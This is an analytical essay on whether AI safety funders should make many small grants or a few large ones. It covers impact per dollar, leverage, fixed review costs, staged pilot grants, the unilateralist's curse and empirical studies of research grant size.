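# Many small grants or a few large ones: grant size, impact per dollar and leverage in AI safety philanthropy

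## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

AI safety philanthropy is private giving to people and organisations that try to reduce the harm advanced artificial intelligence could do. A funder with $100,000 can make twenty grants of $5,000, each enough to fund one person's research for perhaps a month, or give the whole sum to one project. Which plan does more good depends partly on what the recipients do with the money, what they would have done without it, and whether it attracts later money or people, which may be worth far more than the original grant.

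Grants in this field pay for salaries and computing at research organisations, for policy work, for training fellowships for newcomers, and for individuals planning a change of career. Giving has grown quickly from about $9 million in 2017, a figure from *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient supplied the 2025 figure itself and is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The August commitments are a large part of the $2 billion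 that Coefficient is on track to give to all causes this year, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Funding may grow further. The seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic say they will give away 80% of their equity, and charities are preparing to expand, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

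### Impact per dollar

Impact per dollar is the good a grant does divided by its cost. A funder can calculate it for the whole grant (average impact) or for only the last dollars given (marginal impact). Suppose $100,000 lets a small research group finish five useful studies. The average impact is one study per $20,000. If the first $50,000 would have paid for four of those studies, the second $50,000 added only one, so the marginal impact is one study per $50,000. This is an example of diminishing returns, in which each further dollar given to the same project achieves less than the one before.

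The distinction can change a decision. Suppose $5,000 grants to separate individuals yield one comparable study for every $25,000 spent. The group has the better average, producing five studies with $100,000, while twenty small grants produce four. But giving $50,000 to the group and spending the other $50,000 on ten small grants would produce six studies, four from the group and two from the individuals. This assumes the group can work with half the money. Many projects have a minimum viable grant, an amount below which they cannot start or achieve nothing.

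The fixed cost per grant is the time and money a funder spends on finding, judging, paying and following up an award, whatever its size. Splitting a budget into more grants therefore adds to the cost of making them. At $1,000 per grant, twenty grants cost $20,000 to make and one costs $1,000. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, recount how critics attacked a US National Institutes of Health policy to spread money more widely, arguing that smaller grants would need extra scrutiny and more peer review.

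Staff wages can badly understate this cost when few people are trusted to judge grants. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told prospective applicants that a new AI grantmaker there would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Over about 2,000 working hours, that is $15,000 an hour, so spending ten hours on a $5,000 request would delay about $150,000 in other grants. A small fund with more evaluators than money would delay far less.

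The discussion so far credits the grant with everything the grantee does after receiving it. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. If another funder had a 60% chance of paying for the research group's five studies, the grant adds two studies on average, plus whatever the other funder does with the money it saves.

GiveWell, which evaluates charities in global health, makes this adjustment routinely. Its *The fungibility question* gives a real example, a programme of preventive malaria medicine. GiveWell's researchers put the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would step in at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and at 65% in Togo. Partly for that reason, they rate the programme in Sokoto at about 30 times the value of cash transfers and the programme in Togo at about 11 times. When a reader asked where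 the percentages came from, GiveWell acknowledged that they are subjective guesses.

It is even harder to guess whether an AI safety researcher would have done the work without a $5,000 grant. Large foundations may never consider so small a request, so another funder is unlikely to step in. But some applicants could cover $5,000 from their own savings.

### Three meanings of leverage

Leverage is the additional resources that a grant brings to AI safety, per dollar granted. People use the word for at least three effects: attracting later funding, enabling work or careers that would not otherwise have happened, and getting work started sooner.

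Money is the most familiar of these, and even its sums depend on the accounting method. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) illustrates this with an example in which there is no uncertainty about what each party would have done otherwise. A charity spends $5,000 on pills, which causes a government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and together they save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives. Counting everybody's money, the cost per life saved is $10. Discounting the government's share by half, because its alternative was half as effective, lowers the cost to $7.50. GiveWell's newer method counts only the charity's $5,000 and credits it with 750 lives, the 1,000 saved minus the 250 that the government would have saved anyway, which gives about $6.67.

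When two funders share the cost of a project, each can claim that the other's contribution multiplied its own. GiveWell's *Leverage in charity* (2011) describes a deworming charity that receives donated drugs and tells donors they need to pay only for delivery, and a malaria charity that buys bednets and leaves shipping and distribution to its partners. In an extreme case, a charity could ask 50 million people for $1 each, on condition that all the others gave, and promise each of them leverage of 50 million to one. GiveWell concluded that the higher the claimed ratio, the more likely it is that the other funder would have covered the whole cost and is just saving money.

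That warning applies most strongly to small grants, because the leverage ratio divides the money from other funders by the size of the grant. If $200,000 from another funder follows a $5,000 grant, the ratio is 40 to one, compared with two to one if it follows a $100,000 grant. Twenty $5,000 grants also total $100,000, so if only one of the twenty grantees attracts the $200,000, the ratio for the whole programme is two to one. A funder who reports only the successful grant will show twenty times the programme's leverage.

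Foundations disagree about what to count as leverage. Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *GEOList Summary* begins with a grantmaker asking whether to count money from co-funders who would have given it anyway. Such money is follow-on funding (any money a project receives from any funder after its first grant), but it is not leverage, because the grant did not cause it. Funders can also count too little if they look only at the grantee's accounts. The Center for Global Development advises nonprofits to track all the resources they help mobilise for a cause, including money that goes to other organisations.

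Work and careers are harder to express as a ratio. According to 80,000 Hours, when governments set up AI safety institutes, many of the people they hired had gained their experience in grant-supported fellowships or research programmes. Some of them would presumably have been hired without that support, but we can't tell from a headcount how many. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, describes a clearer case in which two researchers leaving a major AI laboratory received seed funding and launched an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks a slower funding decision would probably have lost them.

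Speed can matter even when the work would have happened eventually. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. A nine-month head start matters much more to someone who expects AI systems powerful enough to transform society within a few years than to someone who expects them in thirty years.

The three measures can give very different results for the same grant, as a hypothetical example shows. A physicist receives $5,000 and spends a summer on an AI safety project. Her results win her $200,000 from a physics foundation, which has opened a single round for AI work and would otherwise have spent the money on telescopes. Without the $5,000, she would still have moved into AI safety nine months later, through a fellowship that had already accepted her, but the foundation's round would have closed by then.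 The grant's leverage is therefore 40 to one in money, zero in careers, and nine months of one person's work in time.

If the $200,000 comes instead from an AI safety fund with a fixed budget, the physicist's follow-on funding is the same, but the cause gains no new money. It gains only the difference in value between her project and the one that lost out. In *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, Abraham Rowe (2025) shows that moving $1 million from a use worth 95 units of value per dollar to one worth 105 creates 10 million units, the same gain as moving it from a worthless use to one worth 10. A grantee who attracts an outside donor to a merely decent project may therefore do as much good as one who wins over the best-informed funder in the field. Rowe grants that the argument weakens if the best opportunities differ enormously in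 value, as many AI safety funders believe they do.

### Grant size and what it is easily confused with

Grant size is the amount of money one funder gives in one award. It tends to correlate with several other factors, so a comparison of small and large grants can easily measure the effect of one of those instead.

Donor size and grant size can differ, because large donors' money often reaches people in small amounts. If a foundation gives $1 million to an intermediary that makes 200 grants of $5,000, the same money counts as one large grant from the foundation or 200 small grants to the recipients. Some of the money from large donors may also appear twice in the table of funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, because funders give to one another. Coefficient, for instance, supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making small, fast grants in 2026.

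The size of the recipient organisation doesn't determine the size of the grant either. A university with thousands of staff can receive $5,000 for one student's project, while a new organisation can receive millions. Coefficient recently approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute, twelve days after the first conversation. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

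Those two grants are unusual, because a first grant is normally small. A new project has few people to pay, and the funder knows little about the team, so it would rather see some results before committing more (staged funding). Funds that specialise in small grants therefore aim at beginners. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 and looks for individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Larger sums come later, as with Coefficient's latest grant to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That grant is a renewal of $68 million over three years, more than double Coefficient's support over the previous four years.

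Small grants and first grants are mostly the same grants, so the easiest mistake to make with the evidence is probably to confuse the effect of a grant's size with the effect of its stage. Suppose an evaluator finds that $5,000 grants achieved more per dollar than $500,000 ones. Their size may be the reason. Or they may have done well because they came first, when the project had nothing and might never have started, whereas the large grants went to work that was already running and could have continued on less. Selection biases the comparison in the other direction, since renewals go to projects that have already passed one test. Separating size from stage would require comparing first grants of different sizes to similar projects.

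Grant size is also hard to separate from grant length. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, examined 222,041 grants to large US research universities and found that grants lasting a year longer were about $500,000 larger on average. They suggest that staging may explain part of this pattern. They also surveyed 4,175 professors about hypothetical grants and modelled the value of a grant of amount *A* and duration *D* as proportional to *A*<sup>γ</sup>*D*<sup>1−γ</sup>. They estimated γ at about 0.8, which makes a 1% increase in money worth nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in time. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, and larger grants made researchers more likely to expand existing projects, but both effects were small. Evidence for long grants is therefore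 only weak evidence for large ones. A five-year grant of $100,000, for example, is long but provides only $20,000 a year.

Concentration, unlike the other terms, describes a whole field. Aagaard and colleagues use the word for larger shares of funding going to fewer individuals and groups. Bigger grants are one way this can happen, and *Size matters! On the implications of increasing the size of research grants* (Bloch, Kladakis and Sørensen, 2023) discusses them. But twenty grants of $50,000 to one laboratory also concentrate funding, and large grants can leave it evenly spread if, for example, a hundred laboratories receive $1 million each. Most of the 92 papers that Aagaard and colleagues reviewed lean towards dispersal, partly because returns appear to diminish above some threshold. A grant that counts as small in that literature may not be small elsewhere. The median grant at the universities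 that Myers and Tham studied was $300,000 over three years, so a $100,000 grant would look modest there, although it is twenty times the size of a $5,000 one.

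## Theory: when splitting a budget raises expected impact

Suppose a funder with a fixed budget *B* has plenty of equally promising applicants and must decide how many grants to make and how large to make them. A grant of size *s* does *v*(*s*) good and costs the funder *s* + *c*, where *c* is the fixed cost per grant. The budget covers *B*/(*s* + *c*) grants, so the total good is *B* × *v*(*s*)/(*s* + *c*). Since *B* is fixed, the best grant size is the one that maximizes *v*(*s*)/(*s* + *c*).

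### The best size when projects are alike

Getting a figure out of this requires an assumption about how value grows with money. A convenient one is

*v*(*s*) = *A*(*s* − *m*)<sup>α</sup>

Here *m* is the minimum viable grant and *A* measures the project's quality. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly returns diminish. At α = 0.5, quadrupling the money above the minimum doubles the impact.

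One more dollar raises the grant's value by a fraction α/(*s* − *m*) and the funder's cost by a fraction 1/(*s* + *c*). The funder should go on adding dollars as long as value grows proportionally faster than cost, and stop when α/(*s* − *m*) = 1/(*s* + *c*). Multiplying out gives α(*s* + *c*) = *s* − *m*, and solving for *s* gives the best size:

*s*<sup>∗</sup> = (*m* + α*c*)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.5 this is simply 2*m* + *c*.

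| Fixed cost per grant | Minimum viable grant | Best grant size |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | none | $2,000 |
| $2,000 | $20,000 | $42,000 |
| $75,000 | none | $75,000 |

A funder that spends $400 reviewing each application and accepts one in five spends $2,000 on review for every grant it makes. If its applicants can do useful work with any sum, it should give them about $2,000 each. If they must first leave a job and need at least $20,000 to do so, the best grant is 21 times as large. The $75,000 figure is the cost of five hours of a grantmaker's time at $15,000 an hour, the rate implied by Luke Muehlhauser's figures for Coefficient. That rate is based on counting money delayed by a year as lost. If the delay instead reduces the money's value by only a tenth, five hours cost $7,500, and the best grant is also $7,500.

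Some errors in grant size lose much more impact than others. With a fixed cost of $2,000 and no minimum, a funder who gives $5,000 instead of the ideal $2,000 loses only about 10% of the possible impact, while one who puts a whole $100,000 budget into a single grant loses 72%. With a $20,000 minimum, doubling the ideal $42,000 grant loses 13%, but halving it loses 59%, and a $20,000 grant achieves nothing. A funder who is unsure of the minimum should therefore lean towards the larger grant.

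The best grant size also depends heavily on α, which is a guess for AI safety projects. If α is raised to 0.8, so that returns diminish more slowly, the best size rises from $2,000 to $8,000 with no minimum, and from $42,000 to $108,000 with a $20,000 minimum. As α approaches 1, the best size grows without limit, so the whole budget should go into one grant.

80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* argues that returns can increase while an organisation is small. A fifth employee can easily add more than the fourth did, because a larger team can hire specialists and spread the cost of registering, fundraising and accounting over more work. Output then follows an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The article's example is Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Its number of pledgers roughly doubled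 in 2014 with a staff of five, while the cost per new member was falling. This is weak evidence, since a pledge already spreading by word of mouth would also become cheaper to promote. But if the argument holds, a funder who gives many organisations just enough to start will have many small teams, none of which reaches the steep part of its curve. 80,000 Hours guesses that donors around it were making this mistake.

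An organisation can move up the curve with several small grants, but somebody has to apply for them. In *Grow vs stay small for startup nonprofits*, Sempere (2026) repeats advice that founders should spend about half their time raising money, though he can't remember where he read it. In a team of two, that would be equivalent to one person working full-time. A funder that looks only at its own costs leaves out this time and will choose grants that are too small.

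### Why rare successes are not enough

Successes may well be rare and large, but that alone doesn't show that a funder should back as many projects as possible. Advocates of small grants often argue for doing so on the grounds that nobody can tell in advance which project will transform the field.

Suppose each project has a 10% chance of success, and a project that succeeds does good in proportion to the money it received. A successful $5,000 grant produces one unit of value and a successful $100,000 grant produces 20. Twenty small grants then have an expected value of 2 units (20 × 0.1 × 1), and so does one large grant (0.1 × 20). The chance of at least one success is 88% for the twenty grants (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) and 10% for the single one. That difference matters to a funder who has to show a board some results, but a funder who wants only the highest expected good has no reason to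 prefer either plan.

Venture capital shows how skewed returns can be. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined US start-ups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the total gross return. The most successful investments were not necessarily small, however. In 1999 Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each put $12.5 million into Google, then a new company in a crowded market, and by 2005 Sequoia's stake was worth over $4 billion.

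Something else, such as diminishing returns, has to break the tie between many grants and one. If a successful $100,000 project achieves only about 4.5 times (the square root of 20) as much as a successful $5,000 one, the large grant's expected value falls from 2 units to 0.45. Learning would also break the tie if the small grants show which projects deserve more money.

The remaining case is a goal that needs only one success, such as a vaccine or a method that everybody can copy. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, considered how many competing designs the US Air Force should develop for the same purpose. He found that the case for parallel projects is clearest when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, similarly found that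 when possible payoffs are highly skewed, a sponsor should fund more attempts if each one costs less.

Both results depend on a small grant being enough to fund a real attempt. If a $5,000 grant has the same 10% chance of reaching the goal as a $100,000 one, twenty small grants have an 88% chance of at least one success, against 10% for the single large grant. But if the chance of success is proportional to the money, each $5,000 grant has only a 0.5% chance, and twenty of them together have a 9.5% chance, slightly worse than the single grant, because a second success adds nothing. The 88% figure also holds only if the projects fail independently, and projects that rely on the same mistaken idea will fail together.

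### Going further down the list

The argument so far assumes that all applicants are equally good. In practice, a funder ranks them, and each additional grant goes to a project that looks worse than the previous one. Splitting a budget avoids diminishing returns within each project but means funding lower-ranked projects.

An even split can achieve more or less than a single large grant, depending on how steeply quality falls from one project to the next. Suppose there are twenty projects with α = 0.5 and no minimum, and ignore the fixed cost. If all are equally good, dividing the budget evenly achieves 4.5 times as much as giving everything to one. If each is 5% worse than the one ranked above it, an even split still achieves 2.9 times as much as funding only the top project. If each is half as good as the one above it, the even split achieves less than half as much. In that case, the best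 division gives the top three projects 75%, 19% and 5% of the money, and it achieves only 15% more than giving everything to the top project.

A funder can act on differences in quality only if it can see them. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at a successful venture capital firm gave companies when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and eventual returns was 0.1, and it was even lower in a separate sample of individual investors. Both samples include only companies that the investors chose to fund, so the scores may have been much better at identifying hopeless applicants. This suggests that a funder should set a minimum standard, and should be slow to pick one favourite from the projects that meet it.

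The best grant size can depend on the funder's budget, because a large funder will run out of good small projects sooner than a small one. Sempere thinks that small, talented teams are usually the most cost-effective, but that there are few of them and each can use only a little money. Suppose ten such teams can absorb $50,000 each and produce four units of value per $1,000, while a hundred larger organisations can absorb $1 million each and produce one unit per $1,000. The small teams can use $500,000 in total and produce 2,000 units, while the larger organisations can use $100 million and produce 100,000. Sempere concludes that a community as a whole should accept the lower rate to get the larger total. But a donor with $500,000 should fund the ten teams if nobody else will.

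In essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes that the total benefit of work in a field with many different problems grows roughly with the logarithm of the money spent. Each doubling of spending then buys about the same amount of progress, so going from $10 million to $20 million achieves about as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The marginal dollar is therefore worth about ten times as much in the smaller field.

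Cotton-Barratt considers problems whose difficulty varies by several orders of magnitude. He assumes that harder problems are no more valuable on average, and that about as many problems cost around $10,000 to solve as cost around $100,000 or $1 million. If researchers solve the easiest first, each group yields roughly the same total benefit but costs ten times as much as the one before, so total benefit grows logarithmically with spending. Choosing problems by their ratio of benefit to cost gives a similar curve, and working on all of them at once with equal resources gives a looser match. In one of his spreadsheet models of the equal-resources case, with 100 problems, marginal returns fell by a factor of 1.4 when spending doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, whereas logarithmic returns would fall by a factor of two. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

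Some evidence suggests that real fields behave this way. If returns are logarithmic, exponential growth in spending should produce steady progress. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the US has grown at a roughly constant rate while spending has risen exponentially. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. It found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root one in young fields, where returns diminish more slowly. AI safety is probably closer to a young field. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges, however, that counting first-rate people is a rough way to measure progress.

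The logarithmic curve describes returns across a whole field. In Cotton-Barratt's model, each problem within the field yields nothing until it has received all the funding needed to solve it, so none of this supports giving each project a little. A funder who sees steeply diminishing returns across AI safety might look for neglected problems, but should still give each project it chooses enough to finish.

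The rule also assumes that no discovery is far more valuable than the next, but hits-based giving is based on the belief that some are. Holden Karnofsky made the case for it in 2016, when he and Cari Tuna approved all of Coefficient's grants. He considered a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as good as one that was certain to prevent 500. He expected that the best opportunities would often be long shots, because philanthropists don't need to make a profit or satisfy voters and can back ideas that governments and companies avoid. He thought a funder looking for hits shouldn't insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or expert agreement.

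Karnofsky's argument contains little that favours small grants. Two of his examples, the Rockefeller Foundation and Katharine McCormick, each committed to one line of work. Rockefeller funded agricultural research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and McCormick was by one account the only funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky also wanted grantmakers to know a field deeply before they took such risks. That knowledge is expensive, and in the formula above, a higher fixed cost per grant makes the best grant larger. His examples show that a philanthropist's gamble can succeed spectacularly, but not how often, because he chose them for their success and had no count of similar gambles that failed.

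### Small first grants as tests

The best argument for small grants is that a funder can learn from them where to put the rest of the money. This holds even if small projects are no better than large ones. Suppose a funder has $1 million, a full project costs $100,000, and one project in ten is good. The funder can't tell which ones are good, and the bad ones achieve nothing. Funding ten projects at random yields one good project on average.

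Now suppose a $10,000 pilot reveals a project's quality perfectly, and finishing a good project costs another $90,000. One candidate in ten is good, so each candidate costs $19,000 on average, $10,000 for the pilot and $9,000 for the chance of finishing the project. The budget covers about 53 candidates, and about 5.3 of them are good.

In practice, pilot results are sometimes wrong. If 70% of good projects and 20% of bad ones pass, a quarter of all candidates receive the remaining $90,000, and the average cost per candidate rises to $32,500. The budget then covers about 31 candidates. On average, three of those are good and about 2.2 of the good ones pass the pilot, which is still more than twice as many good projects as the funder would get without pilots.

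| Plan for $1 million | Candidates tried | Good projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten full projects, no pilot | 10 | 1.0 |
| $10,000 pilot, no mistakes | 53 | 5.3 |
| $10,000 pilot, passes 70% of good and 20% of bad | 31 | 2.2 |
| $10,000 pilot, passes a quarter of candidates at random | 31 | 0.8 |
| $50,000 pilot, passes 70% of good and 20% of bad | 16 | 1.1 |

A cheap pilot doesn't have to be very accurate to be worth running. A $10,000 pilot that passes 70% of good projects would pay for itself even if it also passed nearly two-thirds of the bad ones. At $50,000, even the more selective pilot adds almost nothing.

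Staging also means that projects that pass the pilot need two funding decisions instead of one. If each decision costs the funder $2,000, the 70/20 pilot still yields 2.0 good projects, compared with 0.98 from funding blindly. If each costs $75,000, the pilot yields 0.55 and blind funding 0.57. A funder limited more by grantmakers than by money may do better to read the proposals carefully once and pay in full. The calculation also assumes that there are many candidates. If there were only ten, perfect pilots would find the same one good project as blind funding, but for $190,000, leaving the funder $810,000 for something else.

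Economists call the right to continue or stop after a first payment a real option. Kerr and colleagues give an example in which a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected return is $100, so it isn't worth funding outright. Suppose, though, that one such project in ten would pass an early test, and that those that pass have a 10% chance of success. A project that passes is worth $1,000 on average, or $890 after its cost. Since only one in ten passes, the test is worth paying up to $89 for. Staging can therefore make more projects worth trying, as well as save money on failures. Roberts and Weitzman (1979), in *Funding criteria for research, development, and exploration projects*, analyse the general case, in which a sponsor can review a project repeatedly and should allow for those later reviews when deciding whether to start.

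Venture capitalists release money in rounds and tie each round to a milestone, such as proof that a technology works. Kerr and colleagues connect this approach with research by the economist Paul Gompers in 1995. When first tests become cheaper, investors run more of them. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) describes how cheaper ways of starting a company led investors to adopt a "spray and pray" approach, in which they give a little money and little supervision to more start-ups and abandon more of them. Kerr and colleagues cite industry observers who thought that some internet companies that once cost $5 million to set up could start for under $50,000. Many AI safety ideas may be similarly cheap to test, since a researcher can often try one on an existing model in a few weeks.

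The option is valuable only if the funder is willing to stop funding weak projects. Kerr and colleagues report that some of the best venture firms abandon the largest share of their investments, while big companies often keep weak projects going because managers have staked their careers on them. A foundation that renews nearly every grant pays for pilots without using the results. Philanthropists may find it especially hard to stop because they often know their grantees personally and have no falling share price to justify the decision.

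Projects that depend on several rounds of funding can also fail for reasons unrelated to their quality. A company's first round may go well, but money may be scarce by the time it needs more, which investors call financing risk. Larger, less frequent rounds reduce this risk but give the investor fewer chances to stop. Kerr and colleagues argue that financing risk does the most harm to experimental technologies, because they need to raise money most often. In AI safety, a few funders supply most of the money, so a researcher who completes a promising pilot could find that the only suitable funder has changed priorities.

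A test can also attract other people's money if they can check the result. Biotechnology companies raise far more venture money than clean-energy companies, although both need a lot of capital and a long time. One reason, according to Kerr and colleagues, is that pharmaceutical firms will buy drugs that are still being tested. Early trials might raise a drug's chance of becoming a blockbuster from 0.1% to 5%. The buyer can examine the trial data, and a patent protects the purchase. By the same reasoning, a small AI safety grant should attract more follow-on funding if it produces a result that outsiders can verify, such as a working tool or a replicated experiment, than if it only produces a better-informed researcher.

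### Costs that don't divide and pilots that teach nothing

Some projects have no useful small version. In early 2020, raising the world's spending on a Covid vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have made almost no difference, because nobody could develop a vaccine and distribute it to billions of people for close to that amount. An AI safety project that needs a large computing cluster or a team of lawyers has the same problem on a smaller scale. Such projects have a high *m* in the formula.

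A funder with too little money for such a project can still join others, for example by pledging $10,000 on condition that nine more donors do the same. A small grant can also pay for a detailed plan or a first hire. And if the funder is unsure of the threshold, a grant below its best guess may still achieve something, because the true minimum could be lower. However, conditional pledges take time to arrange, and a plan is useful only if somebody eventually pays for the project.

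The same difficulty affects pilots. Kerr and colleagues recount that venture investors lost heavily on biofuels and solar technology before learning that such companies have to build a large plant to show that their costs will be competitive. Ewens and colleagues find that cheaper experiments shifted investment towards ideas that investors could test quickly, and away from complex technologies whose early tests cost more and reveal less. A funder who relies on small pilots could similarly tilt AI safety research towards work that gives a clear answer within three months.

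A very small pilot may be worthless because its result is too weak to change the funder's decision. Suppose a funder will pay for a full project only if it has at least a 20% chance of being good, and initially puts that chance at 10%. If the project passes a pilot that 70% of good projects and 20% of bad ones pass, its chance rises to 28% and the funder goes ahead. But if the pilot is so short that 50% of good projects and 40% of bad ones pass, the chance rises to only 12%, and the funder rejects the project, as it would have without the pilot. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under fairly general conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains that any useful information must then have increasing returns over some range.

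Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information and on who chooses the experiment. If the decision-maker always picks the most useful experiment of a given size, even the first small amount of information has value, and returns diminish from there. If an adversary picks the least useful one, a small amount is almost always worthless. Whitmeyer's proof relies on mixing experiments, and a funder can do something similar with pilots. Instead of giving ten candidates $1,000 each and perhaps learning nothing useful about any of them, it could choose one at random and give it the full $10,000. The model measures information rather than dollars, so it can't be used to estimate what a useful pilot costs, but it suggests that a funder short of money should run fewer pilots before making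 each one smaller.

### When many funders can each say yes

Splitting a budget among independent decision-makers also raises the risk of funding harmful projects. An AI safety project might publish a method that makes dangerous systems easier to build, or lobby so clumsily that legislators lose interest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that well-meaning people acting separately will carry out such projects too often, even if their judgments are fair on average, because the most optimistic member of the group decides. The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

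In their model, *N* people each estimate a project's true value, *V*, with an independent random error. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If the project's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%. The chance that somebody goes ahead is then about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty.

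The risk from the unilateralist's curse depends on how many people can independently approve a project, not on the number of grants. A single funder making twenty small grants to different projects adds no decision-makers. Regranting adds them by giving each expert a separate budget, and a low minimum cost adds them because many more donors can afford a $5,000 project than a $5 million one. If a bad project would achieve nothing, the loss is limited to the grant. The curse matters most where the damage would be large and hard to undo, as when Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859.

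Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including sharing information, taking a majority vote and leaving the decision to one member of the group. Someone who can't consult the others can instead require a higher estimated value before funding, by asking what the project is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. Under their assumptions about the spread of projects and errors, the best threshold for a group of four is an estimated value of 1, compared with zero for a person acting alone. That threshold cuts the chance that any of the four funds the project worth −1 from 50% to about 9%, while a project worth +1 still has a 94% chance of being funded. Karnofsky gave similar advice for a different reason. If a project seems a natural fit for another funder who hasn't supported it, that funder may have had good reasons for declining.

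The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people already have many reasons not to act alone, such as loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things. It argues that another rule favouring conformity would discourage them further. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle, since much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. They add that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Some readers of the essay replied that modern technology makes mistakes harder to reverse, so past experience is a poor guide.

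For grants, the objection seems strong when a project is merely odd and weak when it could do lasting damage. Requiring everyone's agreement can also block good projects. In the same model, if four funders must all approve a project worth +1, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the project goes ahead only about half the time.

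## Studies comparing research grants of different sizes

How large a grant should be depends on how quickly returns diminish, and nobody has measured that for AI safety projects. Much better data exists for science funding, because funders have made hundreds of thousands of grants of different sizes, and researchers can count the papers that followed and how often other scientists cited them.

Aagaard and colleagues reviewed this work. They screened 3,567 records and kept 92 papers, of which 24 had data on funding and research performance. Nineteen of the 24 examined grant size. Two of those found that larger grants were associated with better results, but neither looked for a point where the gains diminish. The other 17 found no effect, a negative effect, or returns that flattened or diminished above some threshold.

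The 17 results out of 19 are less decisive than the count suggests, because they have very different implications for a funder. Gallo and colleagues (2014) sorted 227 biological research projects into nine funding levels, $400,000 apart, and found no significant difference between the levels in the citations a project received. Taken at face value, this means the funder could have cut its largest grants to the size of its smallest without losing citations, though with only about 25 projects per level on average, the study could have missed a real difference. Danthi and colleagues (2015) compared 458 ordinary US grants for heart, lung and blood research, with a median of $1.87 million, with 165 grants from the 2009 stimulus programme, with a median of $1.03 million, and found about the same citation impact per million dollars in both groups. In that case, halving a grant also halves its citation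 impact, so a funder gains nothing by splitting its budget into smaller grants.

According to the review, grants can be too small as well as too large. In *Time to break concentration*, a magazine article about the findings, Aagaard writes that the upper threshold is generally not very high, and that there also seems to be a lower limit below which funding is spread too thinly. He gives no figure for the lower limit, which would matter most to a funder of $5,000 grants.

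### Where returns flatten

The most quoted thresholds come from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its director, Jeremy Berg, analysed the 2,938 investigators who held at least one of the institute's main research grants in 2006 in a post for NIGMS (2010). He added up each investigator's NIH funding from grants of these types for that year and counted the papers linked to those grants from 2007 to mid-2010. The median investigator received $220,000 a year and published six papers. The number of papers and the average standing of the journals rose with funding and peaked at around $700,000 a year. Aagaard and colleagues put the decline at about $750,000 and describe the gains above $250,000–300,000 as modest.

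Berg called the analysis preliminary and advised some scepticism, partly because it left out money from outside the NIH. The results also varied widely at every level of funding. A follow-up, *Another Look at Measuring the Scientific Output and Impact of NIGMS Grants* (Berg, 2010), reported a correlation of 0.14 between an investigator's funding and number of papers. Differences in funding therefore account for about 2% of the variance in the number of papers.

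Returns may hardly diminish below the threshold. NIGMS repeated its analysis with funding from 2009 to 2011 in *Revisiting the Dependence of Scientific Productivity and Impact on Funding Level* (2016). *Examining the Returns to Investment in Science* (Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2017) reports that papers in the repeated analysis increased in proportion to funding up to $300,000. It also cites a later count by Berg, in which investigators with one NIH grant published a median of 11.5 papers and those with two published 23.5. A third grant added far fewer. If the differences in funding caused these differences in output, an agency would get more papers by dividing a $1 million laboratory's budget among several laboratories, but about the same number by dividing a $200,000 grant in two.

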